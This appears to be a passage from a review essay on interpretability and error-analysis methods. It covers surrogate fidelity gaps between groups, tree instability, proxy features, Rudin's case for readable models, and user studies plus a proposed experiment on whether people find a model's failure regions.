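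An accurate description of a group of failures may still not identify their cause. In VibE's test of a model that reconstructs faces, the summary of the worst group was roughly "headscarves and glasses". An engineer found that most of the group's pictures showed the same woman speaking at different events. The engineer then searched all 19,867 faces for headscarves and hats, and separately for glasses, and both sets had significantly higher errors than average. The summary had helped the engineer find a real weakness, but the original group alone could not have shown whether the cause was the headscarf or something particular to that woman. Other summaries, such as "people in various clothing", were too vague to test.

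Zeng and colleagues partly address this problem in another comparison, which measures accuracy on new questions that fit each reported weakness's description, whether or not they resemble the original node. Accuracy was again lowest for the weaknesses that EvalTree reported. However, GPT-4o mini both wrote EvalTree's descriptions and decided which questions fitted them, so the same misreading could have affected both steps.

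The clearest mismatch comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 of its prompts and ranked 64 models at each node. At a node about "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", the small models Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The node contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

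The label probably came from how EvalTree describes skills. It gives GPT-4o mini each prompt with a reference answer, which here was the answer from the strongest model that had responded. If that model politely refused a toxic request, the skill needed to answer would look like ethical communication. An analyst who read only the label and the ranking might have tried to make GPT-4 more inclusive, even though it ranked low largely because voters wanted it to comply.

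## How a rule summary can misdescribe the model

The conditions of a rule in a table are always true of the people it covers, but the rule can still be wrong about what the model predicts for them, or give the right prediction and the wrong reason for it. Both mistakes can occur even when overall fidelity is high.

### Good on average, poor for one group

Suppose a surrogate matches a model's predictions for all 900 loan applicants in one group but for only 20 of the 100 in another. Its overall fidelity is 92%, but it is a poor guide to how the model treats the second group.

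Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity differs between groups of people. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four data sets, then imitated these models with four kinds of surrogate. Two kinds describe the whole model: a small decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other two, LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction at a time with a linear formula. For the trees that imitated the neural networks, the gaps on held-out data were:

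| What the network predicts | Groups | Worst group's fidelity below average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 11.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |

LIME had the largest fidelity gap, at 21.4 points below average for one group of law students. The worst-described group isn't always the smallest. On the income data, the tree appears to have been less faithful to the model for the sex that makes up about two-thirds of the people.

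Only the large gaps are convincing. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gaps exceed zero, but they define each gap so that it can't be negative. Five repetitions with nonzero gaps, however small, therefore give a p-value of about 0.03, which counts as significant. The reoffending test set has only about 600 people, so chance alone would produce a gap of a point or two.

Uneven fidelity can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. A surrogate that matches it on every man but wrongly approves another 10% of women shows no difference between the sexes. Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general relation. If $B$ is the model's prediction and $E$ the surrogate's, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, then

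$$\text{gap}(E) - \text{gap}(B) = \text{mean}_{\text{men}}(E-B) - \text{mean}_{\text{women}}(E-B)$$

where "gap" is the difference between the two approval rates. In the example, the right-hand side is 0 − 0.10, so the surrogate's gap is 10 points too small.

Training the surrogate on equal numbers from each group didn't reduce the gaps on most of the data sets, and it made the gap much larger for one model of deaths in intensive care.

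Gaps between the rules and the model are easier to show than to remove. RuleMatrix already gives each rule's fidelity score, and HSR sets a minimum for it. Neither is enough on its own, because a rule with 90% fidelity may cover 200 applicants and misstate the model's prediction for all 20 who are self-employed. Balagopalan and colleagues advise practitioners to check each group separately. An analyst who doesn't know which groups to check can adapt the error tree, without needing true labels, by marking the cases where the surrogate and the model disagree and fitting rules to those marks.

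### Different rules with the same fidelity

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, trained one random forest on each of eight data sets and imitated each forest 100 times. For each imitation, they generated nine times as many new artificial cases as there were training cases, used the forest to label them, and grew a six-level tree from the labelled cases.

On five of the data sets, each of the 100 runs produced a different tree, although the forest never changed. On the other three, the runs produced 70, 93 and 99 different trees. Someone reading only one tree could not have noticed this, because the trees agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of cases or more, about as often as the more stable trees described below.

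The count somewhat exaggerates the practical difference, because it treats two trees as different even if only one cut point has changed. But a change near the top of a tree affects everything below it.

Trees change from sample to sample when two possible splits are almost equally good. The program compares splits by the Gini index, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in a group. This is the probability that two cases drawn at random from the group belong to different classes, so a good split lowers it. If splitting on income and splitting on savings lower it by nearly the same amount, the program's choice between them depends on the particular sample.

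Zhou and colleagues therefore test each split before accepting it. If $\hat\Delta$ is the best split's lead over a rival, $n$ the number of artificial cases and $s^2$ the variance of the lead for one case, they require

$$\hat\Delta > z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

If the accepted risk that a repeat run would choose a different split is 10%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.28. The 2 is there because the present sample and the repeat both vary. The program adds up the risks from all the rival splits and generates more cases if the total is too high.

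The number of artificial cases needed rises steeply as the lead shrinks. Suppose that with 1,000 cases, a single rival has a 30% chance of winning in a repeat run. Reducing that chance to 10% takes about 6,000 cases. If the rival's chance starts at 45%, reducing it to 10% takes about 104,000.

With up to 500,000 artificial cases for each split, the 100 runs produced between 4 and 41 different trees, depending on the data set. The most common tree appeared 86 times for a depression questionnaire and 13 times for a data set on cars. The questionnaire data came from only 836 people, but some splits still reached the 500,000-case limit.

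Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the test to rule lists. They used lists of at most three rules to imitate a random forest that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant. With 1,000 artificial cases, the most common list appeared in 21 of 100 runs. When the test could increase the number of cases to as many as 100,000, one list appeared in 94 runs.

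That list contains the same three rules as the earlier favourite, with the first two swapped. The first rule covers tumours of irregular shape in one version and ill-defined tumours in people aged 60 or over in the other. In a rule list, this order affects which patients the second rule covers. For comparison, RuleMatrix suggests starting with one artificial case per real one, which would mean 576 artificial cases for the diabetes data.

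*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) makes use of the fact that many surrogates fit equally well. It generates a large set of local surrogates and selects a few by greedy set cover, much as HSR selects rules. It reports that as few as five can often imitate the whole model. However, a case counts as covered if at least one selected surrogate fits it. With two classes, a surrogate that always predicts "yes" and another that always predicts "no" would together cover everything. A useful summary also has to state which surrogate applies to a new case.

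Instability between runs matters less to someone looking for failure regions than to someone explaining the model. If one run produces a rule about young renters and the next doesn't, the model's error rate among young renters stays the same, and the analyst can check it on held-out data. Several runs may turn up more groups to check, along with more false alarms. But an explanation such as "the model uses income first" shouldn't rest on a single run.

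### A feature the model doesn't use

A surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions through a feature that the model doesn't use. In this invented example, a loan model uses only income and predicts default for the 200 applicants with the lowest incomes out of 1,000. Of these 200, 190 live in social housing, as do 10 of the other 800 applicants.

With its default setting, HSR divides income into three bins, and the "low income" bin contains about 333 people. The model predicts default for only 200 of them, so the rule "low income, predict default" has a fidelity of 60% and fails to meet a minimum of 85%. The rule "social housing, predict default" covers 200 people and matches the model's prediction for 190 of them, so it passes with a fidelity of 95%.

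If the surrogate predicts repayment for everyone else, it disagrees with the model on only 20 of the 1,000 applicants, so its overall fidelity is 98%. Removing the housing feature would change none of the model's predictions, but an analyst could easily conclude from the surrogate that the model penalises people for living in social housing.

The rule would also fail if the population changed. If 50 people with good incomes moved into social housing and applied for loans, the rule would predict that all of them would default, while the model would predict that none would.

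Rudin (2018) gives a more serious example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Many models that predict whether a person will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could match the predictions well with a rule that uses race.

Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders can't look at its formula.

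A surrogate tree can split on a feature the model doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does use. A stability test doesn't rule this out, because the same substitute feature can be chosen every time the tree is rebuilt. For example, Zhou and colleagues' surrogate tree for a forest trained on reoffending data has 15 splits, one of them on race. Repeating the procedure shows whether race keeps appearing, but not whether the forest uses race for the cases that reach that split.

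An analyst who can run the model can test whether it uses a feature by changing that feature and leaving the others alone. In the loan example, changing "social housing" to "private housing" would leave all 200 predictions of default as they were, whereas raising the incomes would change them. The test can produce unrealistic people, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of work experience, and the model's behaviour on those may not matter. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) similarly argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that, without assumptions about causes, observational data can't establish whether explanations are fair to different groups.

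Rudin also suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. As a summary, the housing rule is correct and useful, since the model predicts default for 95% of applicants in social housing. The rule also picks out nearly the same people as the model's income threshold, so an unusually high error rate among them would still show up. But someone who took the rule as an explanation could try to repair the model by removing the housing feature, when the model is using income.

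### High fidelity, little insight into performance

A surrogate can also match most of a model's predictions but leave out what makes the model accurate. Suppose a model is right about 90% of applicants, a surrogate is right about 85%, and the two agree on 93%. Since one of the two is right whenever they disagree, the model must be right and the surrogate wrong for 6% of applicants, and the surrogate right and the model wrong for 1%. The model's entire advantage in accuracy comes from the 7% of cases that the surrogate describes incorrectly.

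Eshbaugh found a similar effect in neural networks that predict numbers. One network predicted medical insurance costs, and a linear formula imitated it. The table gives the share of variation that each model accounts for:

| Comparison | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Linear surrogate against the network's predictions (fidelity) | 0.92 |
| Network against true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear formula trained on true costs | 0.78 |
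| Linear surrogate against true costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate was very faithful to the network, but its predictions of insurance costs were less accurate than those of a formula of the same kind trained without the network. Someone who wanted a simple account of what drives insurance costs should have used the formula trained without the network.

The 11-point gap between the two linear formulas is puzzlingly large. If all the figures came from the same cases and each formula were the best possible fit, the gap would have to come from linear errors in the network. Correcting those errors would remove 11 of the 13 points that the network leaves unexplained, which seems implausible for medical costs. Differences between training and test data may account for part of the gap.

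In the California housing experiment described earlier, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's on the middle group but 0.086 lower on the richest tenth. Fidelity was about the same on both groups, so checking it would not have revealed this reversal.

Eshbaugh didn't test rules or classifiers. The arithmetic for the loan model applies to classifiers, but it shows only what can happen. The remedy in both cases is to report fidelity together with the accuracy of the model, the surrogate, and a simple model trained on the true labels.

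### Should a readable model replace the explained one?

If the simple model is about as accurate as the complex one, there seems to be little reason to deploy the complex one. Rudin argues that people should use readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail or medical treatment.

Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any surrogate worth having must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong. She concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model, and must troubleshoot both.

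This argument goes slightly too far, because anyone who can run both models can easily check whether they agree on a particular applicant, so the 10% needn't stay hidden. The argument is stronger when applied to the reasons a rule gives. In the social housing example, the rule agrees with the model on 190 of the 200 people it covers but gives the wrong reason every time.

Rudin's second claim is that readable models often cost little or no accuracy when the data consists of meaningful features. One way to train them is to minimise

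$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i] + \lambda\,\text{size}(f)$$

This formula resembles the one for a surrogate, except that it contains the true label $y_i$ instead of another model's prediction. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the training error by at least one percentage point.

CORELS, a program of this kind, produced a list of three rules from Florida court data. The list predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, it produces false positives and false negatives about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter 1% of those factors incorrectly, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error.

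COMPAS is a favourable example for this argument because, as Rudin notes, experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm and it would probably be readable if it weren't secret. Matching it with three rules doesn't show that three rules can match a good neural network.

Vidal and Ferry offer more general support, noting that many models often predict an outcome about equally well while using different features or structures, so an organisation can look for a readable one among them. The diabetes network in the RuleMatrix study was less than three percentage points more accurate than always predicting "healthy", so it would have been easy to challenge.

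Rudin proposes that organisations shouldn't deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require them to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since it would show what the organisation gains from the opaque model.

A model that is itself a readable set of rules also has regions where it fails, and the rules don't show where those are. But the analyst reads the same rules that make the decisions, so they can't misdescribe the model.

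An opaque model can't always be replaced with a readable one. A regulator or customer may have to examine someone else's model. For photographs and free text, a short list of rules can't replace a neural network, although Rudin argues that designers can build some readability into image models. She also concedes that some high-stakes task might require an opaque model, but says she hasn't come across such a task.

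The required fidelity also depends on how the summary is used. Suppose a surrogate matches a model's predictions for 90% of 10,000 applicants. If an analyst uses it to pick a suspicious group and then counts the model's errors there, a surrogate that is wrong about the group only wastes an hour of the analyst's time. An error matters much more if a bank uses the surrogate to certify that the model treats every group acceptably, because the 1,000 misdescribed applicants could include an entire group of 500 whom the model treats badly. For the same reason, an analyst who finds nothing suspicious in a summary can't conclude that nothing is wrong with the model.

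### An exact tree and its size

Rudin claims that a perfect surrogate makes the original model unnecessary, and people can build such a surrogate for tree ensembles. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, compute the smallest single tree that gives the same prediction as the ensemble for every possible input.

Suppose three tiny trees vote on a loan. The first predicts default if income is below 30,000, the second if income is below 50,000, and the third if savings are below 5,000. The three cut points divide all possible applicants into six cells, and the vote is the same for everyone within a cell:

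| | Income below 30,000 | Income 30,000 to 50,000 | Income above 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings below 5,000 | Default | Default | Repayment |
| Savings above 5,000 | Default | Repayment | Repayment |

A single tree can reproduce this exactly by splitting on savings first. If savings are below 5,000, it predicts default for incomes below 50,000. Otherwise, it predicts default for incomes below 30,000. Splitting on income first would also work but would need three levels instead of two.

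To find the shallowest tree, the algorithm works on blocks of neighbouring cells. If $\Phi(R)$ is the depth that block $R$ needs, then $\Phi(R)=0$ when all its cells have the same prediction. Otherwise,

$$\Phi(R) = 1 + \min_{\text{cuts}} \max\{\Phi(R_1), \Phi(R_2)\}$$

where each cut divides $R$ into the smaller blocks $R_1$ and $R_2$.

The resulting tree has 100% fidelity in every group. It also uses only cut points that occur in the ensemble, so it can't split on a feature that the ensemble doesn't use. In the social housing example, if the model were a forest whose trees split only on income, the exact tree could not split on housing.

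However, the calculation grows quickly. With eight features and ten cut points each, there are about 214 million cells and 360 trillion blocks. Vidal and colleagues use shortcuts to avoid examining most of them and find optimal trees for many practical data sets. But they also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The method also doesn't extend to neural networks.

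The tree can also be large. In the worst case, its depth is the sum of the depths of all the ensemble's trees, so ten trees with three levels of splits each could require 30 levels. Vidal and colleagues report that the depth is usually well below this limit. But the tree must match the ensemble on every possible input, including combinations of values that no real applicant has. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that researchers have found many regions in such trees that don't help to classify the samples.

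An analyst could have a program send labelled cases through the tree and count the model's errors in each leaf, instead of reading the tree themselves. Every leaf would describe the model's prediction correctly. But a leaf with no labelled cases has no measured error rate, and a large exact tree may have many such leaves.

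## Experiments on whether people notice a model's mistakes

Even an exact summary of a model helps only if the reader notices the model's mistakes. The RuleMatrix, SuRE and Divisi studies can't show whether people notice them, because nobody planted a known fault for participants to find. Three experiments published between 2018 and 2023 and a few newer ones come closer to answering this, but none used a rule hierarchy.

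### A clear formula and an overpriced apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people correct a model's large mistakes more often when they can see how it works. In four experiments, they paid 3,800 members of the public on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

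The model was a linear formula that adds a fixed amount to the price for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

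In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more, ending with two unusual ones. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. Someone who noticed this should have given a much lower estimate than the formula's.

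People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made larger errors than people without one, and seeing the formula made the errors larger still. The model helped with ordinary apartments, although people would have done even better by copying its predictions.

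Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why:

| Change | Did people who saw the formula correct less? |
|---|---|
| Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| Participants estimated every price before they met the model | No |
| No change to the display, but no guessing of the model's predictions | Yes |
| The same, with a red warning about the unusual number of bathrooms | No significant difference |

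The last two rows come from one experiment with two unusual apartments. With the warning, the gap between the groups disappeared for one apartment and shrank by about half for the other, where the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment. The results fit this explanation, but the effect is modest. Judging from the test statistics, the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in its two replications.

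Judging one apartment is also different from searching for a region where the model fails. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A readable model can evidently help an expert look for weaknesses, even if it distracts someone judging a single case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list rule lists, decision trees and data scientists among the models and users that still need to be tested.

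The red warning resembles SuRE's shading and RuleMatrix's striped boxes, but a program can flag unusual inputs without true labels.

### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people more like the intended users of rule hierarchies. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a notebook with census data, a model that predicts high incomes, and charts of how each feature affects the predictions. Six had charts of a generalized additive model, and five had SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. Both models were about 90% accurate.

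Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each:

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, too old for a model in use today | 10 of 11 |
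| Too few examples (20 mistakes) to plan improvements | 8 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. The questions also directed people to the right feature, for example by asking how age relates to income. Even so, participants noticed the four problems with particular features in only 11 of 44 possible cases. They noticed the problems with the age of the data and the small number of examples much more often, and they could judge these from general experience.

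The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the charts. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the other participants that the model was reasonable, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds gave the model a high rating for deployment.

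At most 6% of participants could accurately describe what the score on the axis meant for any chart, and about half didn't understand it at all. People with more experience and those who read the charts more accurately tended to give lower deployment ratings.

This is good evidence that people trusted explanations they didn't understand, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused the trust, because no group worked without charts. A model with 90% accuracy may look ready for deployment whatever the charts show, and rearranging the names changed only the charts.

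The students' nearly perfect answers in the SuRE study suggest that rules are easier to read than SHAP scores. But the participant who saw the spike at 38 had read the chart correctly and still accepted the spike. An analyst could just as easily accept the rule "if age is 38, predict high income". Research on misleading explanations has found that a rule summary can lead experts to trust a model they would otherwise reject.

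### Guessing where an image model fails

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing a search for failure regions, because they checked whether people's conclusions were true. Their model detected objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, used embeddings and the model's errors to group similar photographs on which the model did badly.

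Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of photographs, 20 per group. Red borders marked the photographs in which the model had missed the object. For each group, the students described where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza". A third of the groups were random selections of the model's mistakes, and the students didn't know which.

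This produced 180 descriptions. For each one, Johnson and colleagues looked for up to 40 photographs that fitted it, whether or not the model had handled them well. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a general sample of the same object. They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions:

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs in the group that fitted, out of 20 |
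|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over the random mistakes was statistically significant. Even so, about a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups would have led a developer to pursue a weakness that didn't exist or was too small to count.

PlaneSpot's groups were about as easy to describe as Domino's, but the descriptions were less often correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs, so a good fit did not make a description more likely to be true of the model. A description can fit a group and still be wrong because, as with the cars in snow, a program that looks for errors can collect the night-time trains that the model missed and leave out the many that the model found.

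The students also often disagreed. Three of them saw each group, and for the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three gave the same description only 25% of the time. In 30% of cases, all three descriptions differed.

The students had to describe every group, even if they saw no pattern. The study therefore doesn't show how often people would raise a false alarm if they could answer "nothing in particular". Johnson and colleagues also took the photographs for checking from the same set that the programs had searched, so new photographs would have been a stricter test.

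Rules would remove some of this disagreement, because a rule defines exactly which cases belong to its group. But people can still disagree about which condition matters. If a node for low savings and short employment has many errors, one analyst may report low savings and another short employment. The 35% for random mistakes is also a warning to designers of rule tools, since people can sometimes find a real weakness by looking at a plain collection of errors.

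### Newer studies

The most relevant newer study, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025), tested whether people who learn descriptions of a language model's weak areas can predict its mistakes. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, decided for each of 20 multiple-choice questions whether they would use the model. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and decided again for the same questions.

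Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting when the model would fail. The average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. An earlier study found no benefit from the same descriptions, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Someone may know that the model will get a statistics question wrong and still be unable to answer it. Predicting the mistake is the more relevant skill for a developer who wants to find failure regions.

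The gains were uneven. Accuracy at predicting the model's failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell on four subjects, including machine learning (from 50% to 8%) and moral scenarios (from 64% to 12%). On those four, participants seem to have applied descriptions that didn't really fit the questions. Stringham and colleagues also included questions that matched none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the warnings too widely. Participants did much better on these after the teaching but still got 37% wrong.

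The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, was also old by 2025. But the descriptions were far from perfect, so better ones might help people more. Stringham and colleagues tested the program that wrote them on mathematics and health questions, where they already knew the model's weak subjects. Its descriptions scored between 2.4 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

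*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) compared an interactive display with a spreadsheet-style one. Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners used both to look for faulty explanations from models that answer questions about images. They flagged more potential problems when using the interactive display, though some preferred the spreadsheet-style one for inspecting single cases. The higher count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flagged problems were real, because a display can also make people more suspicious of sound explanations. Other evaluations rely on users' opinions. For example, *CLEAR* (2025) reports how useful 12 people found its tool for analysing language models' errors.

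Several newer experiments confirm that explanations can raise confidence or reliance without improving decisions. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports that people scored 2.27 out of 4 before they saw rule-based explanations and 2.23 afterwards, while their confidence in their decisions rose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI system's predictions more often when a language model explained them. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

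In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), non-experts judged whether a classifier's predictions were right, and their accuracy depended on which of two types of explanation they saw. But all these participants judged individual predictions and didn't have to work out which groups the model fails on.

### An experiment with planted failure regions

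None of these studies gave analysts a rule hierarchy, an error tree or a plain table and then counted how many known failure regions the analysts found. Researchers could do this with loan data.

Researchers would need to plant two kinds of fault. To create a fault that affects the model's predictions, they could reverse most of the training labels for self-employed applicants under 25 and leave the held-out labels correct. The model would learn to predict the wrong class for this group, and a surrogate's rules could show this. To create a blind spot, they could leave employment type out of the model's inputs and raise the default rate for self-employed applicants in all the data. Rules fitted to the model's predictions would then be unlikely to separate self-employed applicants from the rest, although the analysts and their tools would still have the employment column.

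The regions should vary in size and be defined by one, two or three conditions. Before the experiment, the researchers should confirm on held-out data that the model does badly in each region. They should also include a model without a planted fault, so that "no failure region found" is sometimes the best answer.

Each analyst would use one of the three displays, chosen at random. As in the apartment experiments, only the display should differ, so everyone would get the same models, labelled cases, training time and time limit. The rule hierarchy would mark errors at each node, as SuRE does. The table would have one applicant per row with the model's mistakes marked. Analysts could sort it, filter it and count errors, because a table without these functions would be too weak a comparison. The analysts would write down the exact conditions that define each region where they suspect the model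 fails.

The researchers would then apply these conditions to held-out applicants. If $R$ is a reported region and $P$ a planted one, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(R,P) = \frac{|R \cap P|}{|R \cup P|}$$

A report could count as a hit if the overlap is at least 50%. It would be a false alarm if the overlap is lower and the model's error rate in the reported region is less than five points above its overall rate. Suppose there are 10,000 held-out applicants, and the planted region is the 300 self-employed people under 25. The model is wrong about 40% of them and 10% of everyone else, so its overall error rate is 10.9%. Three reports might score as follows:

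| Reported region | Applicants | Overlap | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, under 30 | 450 | 67% | 30% | Hit |
| Self-employed | 1,200 | 25% | 17.5% | Neither |
| Renters with low savings | 500 | 0% | 10% | False alarm |

The report on all self-employed people is too broad to count as a hit, but calling it a false alarm would be unfair because the model does perform worse on them. The same applies to a report of a real weakness that nobody planted.

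For the hierarchy and the error tree, a program should also check whether any node overlaps each planted region by at least 50%. This would separate the regions analysts overlooked from those the display never contained. The program could then submit the five worst nodes of each display as its own reports. If these score as well as the analysts' reports, people are adding little to the search.

The researchers should count hits separately for the two kinds of fault, because an average could hide a large difference between them. With a rule hierarchy, people might find most of the faults that affect predictions but almost none of the blind spots.

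The experiment would have to be larger than most studies of these tools. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 40% and 60%, researchers need about 94 independent searches per display. If each analyst examines four models with one planted region each, and results from the same analyst have a correlation of 0.2, the experiment would need about 38 analysts per display, or 114 in total. By comparison, Sivaraman and colleagues observed 13 data scientists using Divisi.
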